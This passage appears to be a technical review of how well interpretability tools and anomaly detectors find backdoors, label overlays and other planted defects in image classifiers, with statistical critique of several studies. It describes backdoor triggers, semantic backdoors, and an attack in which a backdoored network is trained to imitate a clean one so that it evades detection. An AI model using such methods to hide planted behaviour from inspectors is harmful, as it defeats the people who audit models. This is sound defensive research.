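The table gives the number of networks that each tool detected.

| Defect | Networks | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stylised images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training, limit per pixel value | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
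| Adversarial training, limit on the whole change | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number overlaid | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four rows show the stark defects. Five tools were each tested on ten networks, and they detected the defect in 47 of the 50 tests. All three misses were on the network with the weakest adversarial training, which had in effect trained on ordinary photographs.

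Part of this success has little to do with the tools, because Denain and Steinhardt's heat maps always explain the label that the network itself predicts. A normal ResNet-50 is right on about 76% of ordinary photographs and the noise-trained networks on 40% at most. So on at least 36% of photographs, or about 18 in a sample of 50, a normal network gives the right label and a noise-trained one gives a wrong label. The two networks' heat maps for those photographs explain different labels and would probably differ for that reason alone. An engineer could have found the difference between the networks by reading their predictions. Caricatures do not depend on the label, so this doesn't apply to them.

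On the 14 networks with subtle defects, the tools made 26 detections in 70 tests, but a tool can also flag networks by chance. If $k$ of the tested networks were actually normal, they would be equivalent to the 12 reference networks, and the tool would flag at least one of them whenever the highest of the $12 + k$ scores fell among the $k$. The probability of this is $k/(12+k)$, which is 1 in 3 for six networks and 1 in 4 for four. Integrated Gradients' detection of one backdoored network is therefore no evidence that it can detect backdoors. Likewise, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and caricatures each caught a single overlay network, which is no evidence that they can detect overlays.

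The paper doesn't identify that overlay network, but it is quite likely the one with a number on every training image. If so, these three tools detected a stark overlay defect and none of the subtle ones.

Other results are unlikely to be luck. To flag all six backdoored networks, a tool has to rank them in the top six places among 18. There are 18,564 ways to choose six networks from 18, so a random ranking would do this with probability 1 in 18,564. Integrated Gradients flagged all four overlay networks, which has a 1 in 1,820 probability under random ranking. Guided Backpropagation flagged four backdoored networks and Grad-CAM flagged three. The probability of doing at least that well by chance is 1 in 204 for four and about 1 in 41 for three.

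The caricature result is surprising because the 50 photographs contain no triggers. The backdoored networks classified these photographs almost as accurately as normal ones, yet their layers responded to them differently. Training with a backdoor must have altered the features that a network uses for ordinary pictures. That change may have little to do with the backdoor's rule. Half of these networks trained with triggers and wrong labels on 30% to 50% of the images, so they had far fewer correctly labelled photographs to learn from than the reference models. A network trained on half of ImageNet without a backdoor might also produce unusual caricatures. Denain and Steinhardt did not train such a network, so we can't tell how much of the detection is due to the backdoor.

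Integrated Gradients is good at detecting the defect that caricatures mostly miss. The photographs have no numbers printed on them either, so this tool too must be picking up a side effect. The networks may give extra weight to the bottom right corner even when it is empty. The published heat maps would show whether they do. An engineer could run both tools and flag any network that looks abnormal with either one. On these defects, that would catch all ten backdoored and overlay networks, with a false alarm rate of up to 2 in 13.

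Running both would still miss the deleted classes and the blurred faces. The choice of photographs explains much of the failure on deleted classes. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so 50 random photographs have only about a 5% chance of including even one from the deleted class. The tools were in effect explaining predictions that the defect hardly affects. For the caricatures, Denain and Steinhardt suggest another explanation, that classes share most of their features. A network that never saw a Welsh springer spaniel still learned fur, ears and muzzles from the other dogs. Both explanations may be right. An engineer could deal with the first by testing photographs from every class, but with those photographs it would be quicker to count the network's correct answers in each class.

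### The choice of image distance

Denain and Steinhardt repeated the detection test with VGG and SqueezeNet in place of AlexNet inside LPIPS, which changed only the measure of how different the heat maps and caricatures look. The tools still detected nearly all stark defects and missed most subtle ones, and Denain and Steinhardt describe their results as robust to the choice of network. Individual results depend much more on that choice. The next table shows how many of the six backdoored networks each tool detected.

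| Tool | AlexNet | VGG | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Guided Backpropagation's result, as a share of the six networks, is 0.67, 0.17 or 0.83, depending on which comparison network LPIPS uses. It could rank as the second-best tool for backdoors or as no better than chance. Its maps consist of fine lines, and the three comparison networks may well react differently to them. Grad-CAM's maps show rough patches and give the same result with all three. LPIPS is trusted because of its results on photographs, and nobody has shown which version, if any, matches what an engineer would notice in a heat map. So it would be unwise to rank two tools on a difference of one or two networks in the main table. The results for caricatures on backdoors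 and for Integrated Gradients on overlays hold with all three distances.

How well caricatures detect backdoors also depends on the layer. With AlexNet as the comparison network, caricatures of a single layer detected between zero and five of the backdoored networks, while the average over all seven layers detected six. Averaging probably helps because the accidental differences between normal networks vary from layer to layer and partly cancel out.

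With so many variants, a few detections will occur by accident. VGG and SqueezeNet produced four for defects that no tool caught in the main results. Guided Backpropagation flagged one missing-class network with each, Guided Grad-CAM flagged one with VGG, and the caricatures of one late layer flagged the blurred-face network with SqueezeNet. Counting single layers and the layer average, there are 12 variants of the tools, which makes 144 tests across three distances and four networks. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 13, about 11 of these tests should flag a network even if every network were normal. The tests overlap too much to conclude anything from the lower number, but the four detections are clearly not evidence that a tool can notice these defects.

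Given the low number, Denain and Steinhardt probably avoided the mistake of comparing each reference model with itself. That mistake would have lowered every reference score by a twelfth, so a nearly normal network would have scored about 9% above the typical reference model. The tools would then probably have flagged the missing-class networks repeatedly.

### Comparing one damaged network with one normal network

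Earlier studies used a simpler design, in which the experimenter damages a network, draws heat maps for the same pictures before and after, and measures how similar they are. If the maps hardly change, the tool cannot reveal the damage. The randomisation experiment in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* had this design, and Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues repeated the experiment on VGG-16 with 200 ImageNet images and a wider range of tools. When they randomised the higher layers, the maps from a group of methods barely changed, either to the eye or by measurement. These methods included DeconvNet, DeepTaylor, PatternNet, Pattern Attribution and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

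Like Guided Backpropagation, all these methods alter the gradient calculation so that positive contributions dominate. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) that explains why this goes wrong. Each step back through a layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix. If the matrices have no negative entries, the product of many of them approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input into the same pattern, differing only in overall size.

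A small example shows the effect. Let each layer multiply by

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and let the higher layers pass down either $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, which are as different as two such lists can be. After four layers, the first has become $(41, 40)$ and the second $(40, 41)$. Software rescales a heat map before displaying it, so the two would look almost identical. Whatever the higher layers contributed has disappeared on the way down. The ordinary gradient keeps its negative numbers, so nothing forces different inputs towards the same pattern in this way.

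This seems to conflict with the detection table, in which Guided Backpropagation caught 15 of the 24 defective networks. But those networks trained on altered images from the start, so their lower layers also differ from those of the reference models, and the method responds to lower layers. Guided Backpropagation will probably do worse on a defect that affects only the higher layers. Engineers commonly adapt a network to a new task by retraining only its last few layers, and doing this with bad data could introduce such a defect.

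Adebayo and colleagues used the same design for wrong labels. They made heat maps of a training picture from two networks with the same settings. One network had trained with the correct label for that picture, and the other with a wrong label, one of the 10% that the team had swapped. They compared the maps using SSIM (structural similarity), which measures how alike two images are in brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when they are identical. Across all the tools, similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, and the team concluded that heat maps might be ineffective for finding mislabelled pictures.

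These numbers are hard to interpret without reference models, because even two networks trained on the correct label would produce different maps if their seeds differed. If the similarity between those maps were 0.75, a value of 0.73 would mean that the wrong label made almost no difference, whereas if it were 0.98, the same value would mean that the label made a large difference. Adebayo and colleagues provide one point of comparison. In their experiment on birds in front of sky, a map of random noise has a similarity of almost exactly zero to a real heat map. This baseline is too low, because two heat maps of the same picture have much in common whatever the networks learned. Their conclusion may well be correct, but the anomaly score would have been a better test of it.

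There is good reason to expect wrong labels to leave heat maps unchanged, because a heat map marks the pixels that matter for a label. A network that has memorised a photograph of a dog as "bird" can use the dog's head and outline to recognise the photograph, and a network that learned the correct label uses the same pixels to recognise a dog. When both networks use the same pixels, marking those pixels more accurately would not help a tool tell the networks apart.

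The choice of similarity measure can also hide a difference between heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues drew heat maps for small pictures of clothing from two networks, one trained on such pictures and one trained on ImageNet, which contains none like them. For Integrated Gradients, the SSIM between the two networks' maps was 0.67, high enough for the maps to seem similar. But the correlation between their rankings of pixels by importance was $-0.002$, or almost zero. The pictures show bright clothes on a black background, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always assigns zero importance to black pixels. Much of the similarity measured by SSIM may come from this shared background. A person comparing the maps by eye is likely to overestimate their similarity in the same way.

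### Detection from a pool of trusted models

More recent work on backdoors still uses trusted references but mostly does without heat maps. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2025), Berta, Danner and colleagues look for what they call semantic backdoors. The trigger is a whole kind of picture unrelated to the task, so there is no patch for a detector to find. For instance, a network that sorts animals and vehicles might label all fruit and vegetables as "horse".

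In Berta and colleagues' scenario, a consumer protection authority orders a network from a company that trains models for customers. The authority supplies the training images and knows the training settings, so it can train its own copies. It trains 14 clean networks and 14 with semantic backdoors that it chooses. It then runs the same pictures through the company's network and the clean ones, and measures how far apart their lists of label scores are. The score for the company's network is its median distance from the clean networks. When the researchers score a clean network from the pool, they compare it only with the other clean ones.

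The authority sets the threshold differently from Denain and Steinhardt. It has poisoned networks as well as clean ones, so it can choose the threshold that best separates the two. Berta and colleagues measure success with Youden's $J$, which is the share of poisoned networks caught plus the share of clean networks passed, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect result is 1. With 28 networks, a $J$ of 0.86 means the method classified 26 correctly, and a $J$ of at least 0.36 is better than guessing at the usual 5% significance level.

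With ordinary test pictures, the method reached a $J$ of 0.86 on normally trained networks, both for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and for a ten-class selection from ImageNet. When the authority asked for adversarial training, the results were between 0.86 and 1. Existing backdoor detectors scored only 0 to 0.43 on the normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, as expected, since they mostly look for small triggers. The 0.86 somewhat overstates the method's performance, because Berta and colleagues chose its settings after comparing 100 combinations of pictures, distances and averages on these same pools. With the same settings and ordinary test pictures, $J$ was only 0.43 for a set of dog breeds and 0.50 for a set of faces.

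These results matter for interpretability tools because they come from the networks' outputs alone. If the label scores for ordinary pictures are enough to reveal that a network is backdoored, a heat map that also reveals it adds nothing to detection. Denain and Steinhardt did not include a baseline that uses only outputs. Adding one would take little work, since it needs only the outputs of their 36 networks for the same 50 photographs, and it might show that some of the detections in their table need no interpretability tool.

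A dishonest company could train its backdoored network to imitate a clean one on ordinary pictures. Berta and colleagues tried this attack and found that it made ordinary pictures much less useful for detecting backdoors. They did better with artificial pictures generated from the suspect network. The generator searches for pictures that the network confidently assigns to a class but that activate its last hidden layer quite differently from real pictures of that class. Across 25 clean and 25 poisoned networks, some of them trained with this attack, the average $J$ was 0.68 with these artificial pictures and 0.39 with ordinary test pictures.

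The method classifies a network only as clean or poisoned. It can also raise a false alarm for a harmless reason, such as a company cutting training short to save money. The artificial pictures sometimes hint at the cause. For the network that labelled fruit and vegetables as "horse", the pictures generated for the horse class looked like fruit. But Berta and colleagues did not test whether a person could work out the backdoor from such pictures. The authority also needs roughly a hundred times as much computation as it takes to train one network, although it can reuse the pool and threshold as long as the task stays secret.

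### Detection from a set of trusted pictures

Someone who has only the finished network cannot train a pool of trusted networks. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead use a small set of trusted pictures, on which the user is confident that the network works normally. For each new picture, their method tests whether the network processes it in the same way as the trusted ones.

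The method makes many small random changes to the network's weights and, after each one, records the loss on every trusted picture and on the new picture. The new picture's correct label is unknown, so the method computes its loss against the label the unaltered network predicted. If the network recognises both a trusted aeroplane and a new aeroplane by their wings, a change that damages its wing detection will raise both losses, so over many changes the two losses rise and fall together. If the network labels the new picture "aeroplane" because of a checkerboard trigger, the picture's loss depends on other weights and moves more or less independently. For each class, the method averages how closely the new picture's loss follows the losses of the trusted pictures in that class. It flags the new picture as suspicious if the highest of these averages is low.

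Keenan and colleagues give a reason why this should work for subtle defects in particular. Some combinations of weights strongly affect the network's loss on ordinary pictures, while others can change without much effect. A defect that used the first kind would noticeably lower ordinary accuracy, so a defect that leaves accuracy alone must depend mainly on the second kind. Changing those weights disturbs the predictions for trigger pictures but not those for trusted pictures. In real networks the separation is only partial, so detection is possible but not guaranteed.

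They tested the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks, with seven kinds of backdoor and four sets of pictures. They report the defence effectiveness rating,

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

where $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is the fall in the backdoor's success rate when the user rejects suspicious pictures, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is the fall in accuracy on clean pictures. Suppose rejection cuts a backdoor's success rate from 95% to 5% but costs 4 points of accuracy. The rating is $(0.90 - 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93$. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5.

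With 5% of the training images poisoned, the method's average rating was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating for every defence that scores images, including their own. That makes the comparison fair, but a user who has no trigger images could not choose the threshold this way. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting it to reject a fixed share of the trusted images, such as 5%.

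The advantage shrinks when fewer training images are poisoned. At 0.1%, the method was rated 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59, neither far above the rating for doing nothing. The rating itself may explain some of this, because a badly learned backdoor has a low success rate to begin with, which can't fall much further. Still, Casper and colleagues planted working backdoors with even smaller shares, and Denain and Steinhardt's most heavily poisoned models used a share several hundred times as large. Detection rates from tests with such different shares are not comparable.

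Because the method tests individual pictures, it can't certify a network as sound before anyone uses it. It can't detect a backdoor until the network is given a picture containing the trigger. When it flags a picture, the user learns that the network handled it unusually, but not which feature was responsible. Keenan and colleagues leave that question to interpretability tools, which could at least start from the flagged picture.

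## Testing whether a tool points to the affected images and pixels

An engineer who knows that a network is defective still has to find which pictures it mishandles and which part of each picture is responsible. Experimenters can test tools on both questions because they know which pictures contain a planted trigger and where it is. Tools have been better at identifying the affected pictures than the responsible pixels, partly because a trigger can change a heat map without being highlighted in it.

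### Ranking normal and affected images

For each defective network, Denain and Steinhardt took 40 normal images and 40 affected ones. They made the affected images by adding the trigger for a backdoored network and printing the class number for an overlay network. They used photographs of the missing class for a network with that defect, and harmonica photographs that include a face for the network trained on blurred faces. They then computed each image's anomaly score, which compares the tool's output for the defective network with its outputs for the reference models. If the tool localises the defect, the affected images should have higher scores.

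They measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen affected image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose four normal images score 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and four affected images score 1.05, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5. The affected image at 1.05 scores higher than two of the normal images, the one at 1.2 scores higher than three, and the other two score higher than all four. The affected image therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is $13/16 \approx 0.81$. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and one of about 0.5 is no better than chance.

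The table gives the range of AUROC values for each tool. Caricatures have separate values for each of seven layers.

| Tool | Backdoor (6 networks) | Missing class (3) | Number on 10–50% of images (3) | Number on every image (1) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.00 | 0.43–0.69 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94–0.99 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
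| Grad-CAM | 0.95–0.99 | 0.58–0.81 | 0.53–0.55 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.96–1.00 | 0.40–0.74 | 0.51–0.70 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Caricatures, first six layers | 0.37–0.80 | 0.32–0.67 | 0.40–0.57 | 0.39–0.77 | 0.28–0.82 |
| Caricatures, last layer | 0.69–0.93 | 0.46–0.51 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The four attribution tools separate trigger images from normal ones almost perfectly, but no tool does well on every defect. Denain and Steinhardt treat 0.7 as the lowest acceptable value, and only 31% of all values exceed it. For missing classes, only 2 of 33 values exceed 0.7, both for the Welsh springer spaniel. They report that 54% of all values lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the 95% range they give for random guessing.

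That range is too narrow. If the scores of normal and affected images come from the same distribution, the standard deviation of the AUROC follows from the rank-sum formula,

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{81}{12 \times 40 \times 40}} \approx 0.065$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images in the two groups. The 95% range is therefore $0.5 \pm 1.96 \times 0.065$, or about 0.37 to 0.63. A guessing tool would land outside 0.4 to 0.6 about 12% of the time, and the narrower range would need about 65 images in each group. The correction raises the share of values that look like guessing only slightly, to 57% or 58%. It matters more for single values such as 0.61 or 0.62, which may seem to show a weak ability but are well within chance. With 154 values in total, about eight would fall outside even the wider range if no tool worked at all.

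A tool with a high AUROC can also flag mostly normal images if the trigger is rare. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of trigger images and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones. In the experiment, half the images have the trigger, so 90% of the flagged images would have it. If only 1 image in 1,000 has the trigger, the same threshold applied to 100,000 images flags 90 trigger images and 9,990 normal ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged images would be affected.

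### Why detection and localisation come apart

Integrated Gradients separated trigger images from normal ones with an AUROC of at least 0.94 but flagged only one of the six backdoored networks. Caricatures flagged all six, but most of their layers barely separated the two kinds of image.

The detection test compares a network's scores on ordinary photographs with those of the reference models, while the localisation test compares the same network's scores on two groups of images. If a tool scores a backdoored network at 1.0 on ordinary photographs and 1.4 on trigger images, the network looks normal in the detection test, which has no trigger images, but the localisation AUROC is close to 1. If another tool gives 1.2 for both groups, it may flag the network, but its localisation AUROC will be 0.5. Integrated Gradients behaves like the first tool and most caricature layers like the second.

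The same split appears between caricatures of different layers. Caricatures of one middle layer detected five of the six backdoored networks, but their AUROC on trigger images was only 0.50 to 0.56. Caricatures of the last layer detected none of the networks, but their AUROC was 0.69 to 0.93. This makes sense if backdoor training changes middle layers for all images, while the last layer, which is close to the prediction, changes mainly when a trigger alters the label.

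A change of label may also explain much of the attribution tools' success. On a trigger image, the backdoored network predicts the planted wrong label and the reference models do not, so their heat maps explain different labels. An engineer could instead simply check whether the suspect network's label differs from a reference model's. If the two disagree on a share $p_a$ of affected images and $p_n$ of normal ones, this check has an AUROC of

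$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_a - p_n}{2}$$

when ties count as half. Suppose two networks disagree on 20% of ordinary photographs and on all trigger images. The check gets 0.90 without any heat map, and comparing against all 12 reference models would probably improve it.

The check might score higher than the tools on missing classes. A network trained without academic gowns can't output that label. If the reference model gives the label to 75% of academic gown photographs, the two networks' labels differ on at least those photographs, and the check scores at least 0.78. Excluding the caricatures, the tools scored between 0.40 and 0.61 for this class. The network trained without the class probably chooses a label for something similar, so its heat map may well highlight the same clothing as a normal network's.

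The overlays are a better test of heat maps than the backdoors. The printed number is the correct one and gives the network no reason to change a correct label, so comparing labels would reveal little. When half the training images or fewer carried a number, Integrated Gradients still reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.85, and Guided Backpropagation reached 0.72 to 0.80. These values are lower than those for backdoors, but they are better evidence that a heat map gives information the network's outputs don't. Denain and Steinhardt were puzzled that attribution tools did worse on overlays than on backdoors, since both put a distinctive mark in the picture. The unchanged label is a likely reason. Printing wrong numbers on the images and computing the AUROC again could test this.

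### Scores below one half

Denain and Steinhardt were also surprised that localisation did not improve as more training images carried a number. For Integrated Gradients, the AUROC fell to 0.42 when every training image had one. That is within the chance range, but the AUROC was below 0.4 with both of the other image distances, so the low value may not be due to chance.

This result has a plausible explanation. Every picture in this network's training set contained a number, and the network does badly on ordinary photographs. On a photograph with the correct number, it probably gives the correct label, as a normal network usually does. The "affected" images are therefore the ones on which it behaves most normally, and a tool that responds to unusual behaviour should give them lower scores. The tool then gets a low AUROC because the experimenter labelled the two groups the wrong way round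 for this network.

The other odd value is 0.28, for caricatures of the earliest layer on the network trained with blurred faces. It is more than three standard deviations below 0.5, and it was similarly low with the other distances. Denain and Steinhardt saw no reason for a result worse than guessing. The score may reflect the kind of picture rather than the defect. The affected images are all photographs of people with harmonicas, while the normal images come from the whole of ImageNet. If a network's early layers process such photographs much as the reference models do, these images will get low scores whether or not the faces were blurred in training.

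To check this, the experimenter could run the same 80 images through a normal network that is not among the reference models. If its AUROC is also about 0.28, the result is not due to blurred faces. Denain and Steinhardt do not report such a control. Running it on several normal networks would also give a more realistic range of AUROCs expected by chance. The rank-sum formula treats the 40 affected images as independent, but one random quirk in how a network handles harmonicas could shift all 40 scores together.

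High values need this control as much as low ones. Grad-CAM's value of 0.81 for the missing spaniel class may mean that the tool detected the defect, or that one network's maps of dogs happen to be unusual. Controls would take little work, since any of the 12 reference models could serve as the held-out network.

### A mask for the background

A tool that identifies the right picture may still highlight the wrong part of it. To test this, experimenters compare the tool's heat map with a mask, an image that marks the pixels the network is known to use. If the mask were instead drawn around the object in an ordinary photograph, people could accept a heat map because it highlights what they would have looked at themselves, which *AttributionLab* (2023) describes as confirmation bias.

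Adebayo and colleagues built their 2020 masks for the network trained on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. Their strict mask gives every background pixel full importance and every animal pixel none. Their relaxed mask also gives the animal zero importance, but it gives the background the values the tool produces for a picture of the background alone. They used structural similarity (SSIM) to compare both masks with the heat maps from 15 tools on 190 images.

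With the relaxed mask, every tool scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and the team concluded that the tools identify the background. With the strict mask, most scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two scored below 0.08. One of these was VarGrad, which adds random noise to the picture many times and measures how much the gradient varies. VarGrad also had the highest score with the relaxed mask, 0.98. Its maps are probably dark almost everywhere, which would make them very similar to each other but very different from a bright background.

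The relaxed mask is a weak test because it comes from the tool being evaluated. An edge detector, which ignores the network, would draw the same bamboo stalks with or without a dog in front of them, so it could match its own relaxed mask well everywhere except on the animal. A high score shows that the tool treats the background consistently, but not that the network uses the background.

The strict mask has a different problem. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same data and found it highly accurate on backgrounds alone, animals alone, and both together. The network could evidently use the animal too, so a heat map that highlights the dog may be correct. Cutting out the dog also doesn't remove all information about it, because it leaves a dog-shaped hole in the bamboo.

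### Pasted patches and an edge detector

A backdoor with a pasted patch gives a clearer mask. Casper and colleagues marked the patch's pixels 1 and all others 0, and measured the correlation between this mask and each tool's heat map. They tested 16 attribution tools on 100 pictures, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same patch triggers. They used an edge detector as a baseline.

Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Occlusion slides a blank square across the picture and records how far the label's score falls at each position. Five more tools beat the edge detector modestly on average: the plain gradient, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling. Feature ablation blanks groups of pixels, and LIME hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. The other ten tools, including Integrated Gradients,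 Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did no better than the edge detector on average.

This is compatible with the near-perfect AUROC values for the same three tools on backdoors, because the AUROC measures whether the heat map changes when a trigger appears, while the correlation measures whether the map highlights the trigger. A map can change completely because it now explains the label "bullfrog" and still spread most of its highlighting over the rest of the photograph.

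Ranking tools by correlation with the mask can favour a tool that highlights too much over one that highlights only what the network uses. If a tool highlights the whole patch, about 8% of the picture, and an equally large area elsewhere, the correlation is 0.67. If it highlights only a quarter of the patch, the correlation is 0.48, even if that quarter is all the network uses. The mask records where the experimenter put the trigger, but the network may have learned only part of it, such as the smiley emoji's mouth.

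Positive and negative values cause a larger problem. Integrated Gradients often gives neighbouring pixels opposite signs. If a map has $+1$ on half of the patch's pixels, $-1$ on the other half, and zero elsewhere, a person looking at the strength of the colours would see the patch at once, but the map's correlation with the mask would be exactly zero. Casper and colleagues used maps with values from $-1$ to $1$, so they may have penalised such tools for their signs rather than their choice of pixels. Repeating the comparison with absolute values would show how much of the failure remains.

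### Drawing a box around the highlighted area

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) tested seven attribution tools on 36 backdoored VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet networks. Half the networks had a single backdoor, triggered by a grey-scale square that was 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide and appeared either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other networks each had eight backdoors, with small triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape.

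They predicted the trigger's position from each heat map by running an edge detector on the map and drawing the smallest rectangle around all the edges. Their first measure is intersection over union, the area this box shares with the true trigger divided by the total area the two cover. For the second, the recovering rate, they replaced the pixels inside the box with those of the original photograph and counted how often the network then gave the correct label.

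No tool was best in every test. The overlap for networks with one backdoor ranged from 0.02 to 0.80, depending on the tool, network and trigger. LIME had the best recovering rate for 8 of the 18 networks with one backdoor and 14 of the 18 with several. Lin and colleagues concluded that only LIME can uncover the whole trigger.

That conclusion depends heavily on the recovering rate, which does not penalize oversized boxes. A box around the entire picture would restore the original photograph and get an excellent rate. For triggers of different shapes, LIME's recovering rate was 0.75 to 1.00, but its overlap was only 0.13 to 0.18. If a box contains the whole trigger and has an overlap of 0.17, it is about six times as large as the trigger. Such a box would be good enough for removing the trigger, but an engineer who wanted to know what the trigger was would have to search inside it.

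Grad-CAM shows the same pattern on ResNet-50. With a trigger 20 pixels wide in the corner, its recovering rate was 1.00 but its overlap was only 0.16. This is expected because a single cell of its coarse grid is larger than the trigger.

A nearly correct heat map can also have a low recovering rate. Lin and colleagues found cases where the box covered nearly all of the trigger, but the remaining strip was enough to produce the wrong label.

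### Making sure the network needs the cue

Both patches and backgrounds leave some doubt about which pixels a network uses. Zhou and colleagues removed most of this doubt by making the rest of the picture useless for predicting the label. They collected photographs of similar bird species, took two species at a time, and replaced the true labels with random ones. They then added an artefact to every picture with the positive label. The artefact was one of five kinds: a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noisy pixels, or a watermark with "IMG" and four digits.

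No network can predict random labels from the birds, so without the artefact a network's expected accuracy on new pictures is 50%. The team trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way, and 70 of them got more than 95% of their test pictures right. With 200 test pictures, the chance of guessing at least 190 correctly is less than 1 in $10^{43}$, so these 70 networks must have used the artefact.

The correct region needs some care, because a network can also use the absence of an artefact. Suppose positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. The network could ignore the bottom and predict "negative" whenever the top is empty. A heat map that highlights the empty top edge is then correct, although a mask of the visible watermark would count it as wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore used the joint region, which includes every place where an artefact could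 appear for any label. They scored each tool by the share of its attribution inside this region $R$,

$$\mathrm{Attr}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. For a network that relies only on the artefact, the share should be close to 100%.

None of the five tools was consistently close to perfect. SHAP did best. It estimates each pixel's Shapley value, which is the pixel's average contribution to the output when features are added in different orders. On average, 69% of SHAP's attribution fell inside a region that covered 40% of the picture. Random highlighting would get 40%, so SHAP was about halfway between random and perfect. Its results varied greatly with the kind of artefact. The tools often did better on pictures with a watermark than on those without one, so a heat map for a negative prediction can be especially misleading.

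A region can stand out to a person and still score low on this measure. Suppose the region covers 10% of the picture and its pixels are five times as bright as the rest in the attribution map. A person would notice it immediately, but its share of the attribution is only $0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 36\%$. A low share can come from faint highlighting spread across a large picture as well as from a bright spot in the wrong place.

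This problem affects three further experiments less, because they measure how the share changes. In the first, the team measured it at intervals during training, as the network learned to rely on the artefact. The share rose clearly and consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. In the second, they made the artefacts more or less visible, for instance by printing the watermark in letters from 7 to 15 pixels high. Again, only SHAP on watermarks improved steadily with visibility. This improvement is of limited use to engineers, who most need a tool for artefacts that are hard to see.

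In the third, they kept each true label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, which made the birds partly useful again. The Shapley rule then gives a minimum share for the artefact. For a perfect network, accuracy is 1 with the artefact, at most $r$ with the bird alone, and 0.5 with neither. Adding the artefact first raises accuracy by 0.5, and adding it after the bird raises it by at least $1 - r$. Its average contribution is at least $(1.5 - r)/2$ out of a total gain of 0.5, so its share is at least $1.5 - r$. With $r = 0.7$, at least 80% of the attribution should go to the artefact. SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values, but it showed the expected fall in the artefact's share only for watermarks.

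### Highlighting an object that the network ignores

A tool can also fail by highlighting something the network does not use. To test for this, Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene, so a pasted dog should matter much more to the object classifier.

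They confirmed this by removing parts of the pictures. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is chance for ten classes, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8%. Zhou and colleagues argue that a network may fail on grey pictures just because it was not trained on any. But the object network got 93.1% on the same grey pictures, so an unfamiliar background alone does not ruin a network's predictions.

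Yang and Kim then measured how much more a tool highlights the object in the object network than in the scene network. TCAV, the concept test, showed the largest contrast, closely followed by Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed little between networks, and the outline of a dog stayed visible whether or not the dog mattered to the classification.

Their next test used only the scene network. For each picture, they compared the average highlighting of the pasted object with the average highlighting of the piece of scene it covered. The object should be highlighted less, because covering part of the scene slightly worsened the network's performance. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed most often.

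The last test used a pasted dog whose pixels had been adjusted until adding it barely changed any label score. In one example, adding the dog moved the vector of scores by a distance of 0.2, compared with the vector's length of 31.9. In over 80% of pictures, every tool except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still highlighted the area much more after the dog was added.

This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because an unchanged score does not prove that the network ignores the dog. Some of the dog's pixels may raise the label's score while others lower it by the same amount. Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, so in that case a correct map could become brighter. The scene network is better evidence because its training images showed every kind of object in every kind of scene, so the objects did not help it predict the scene.

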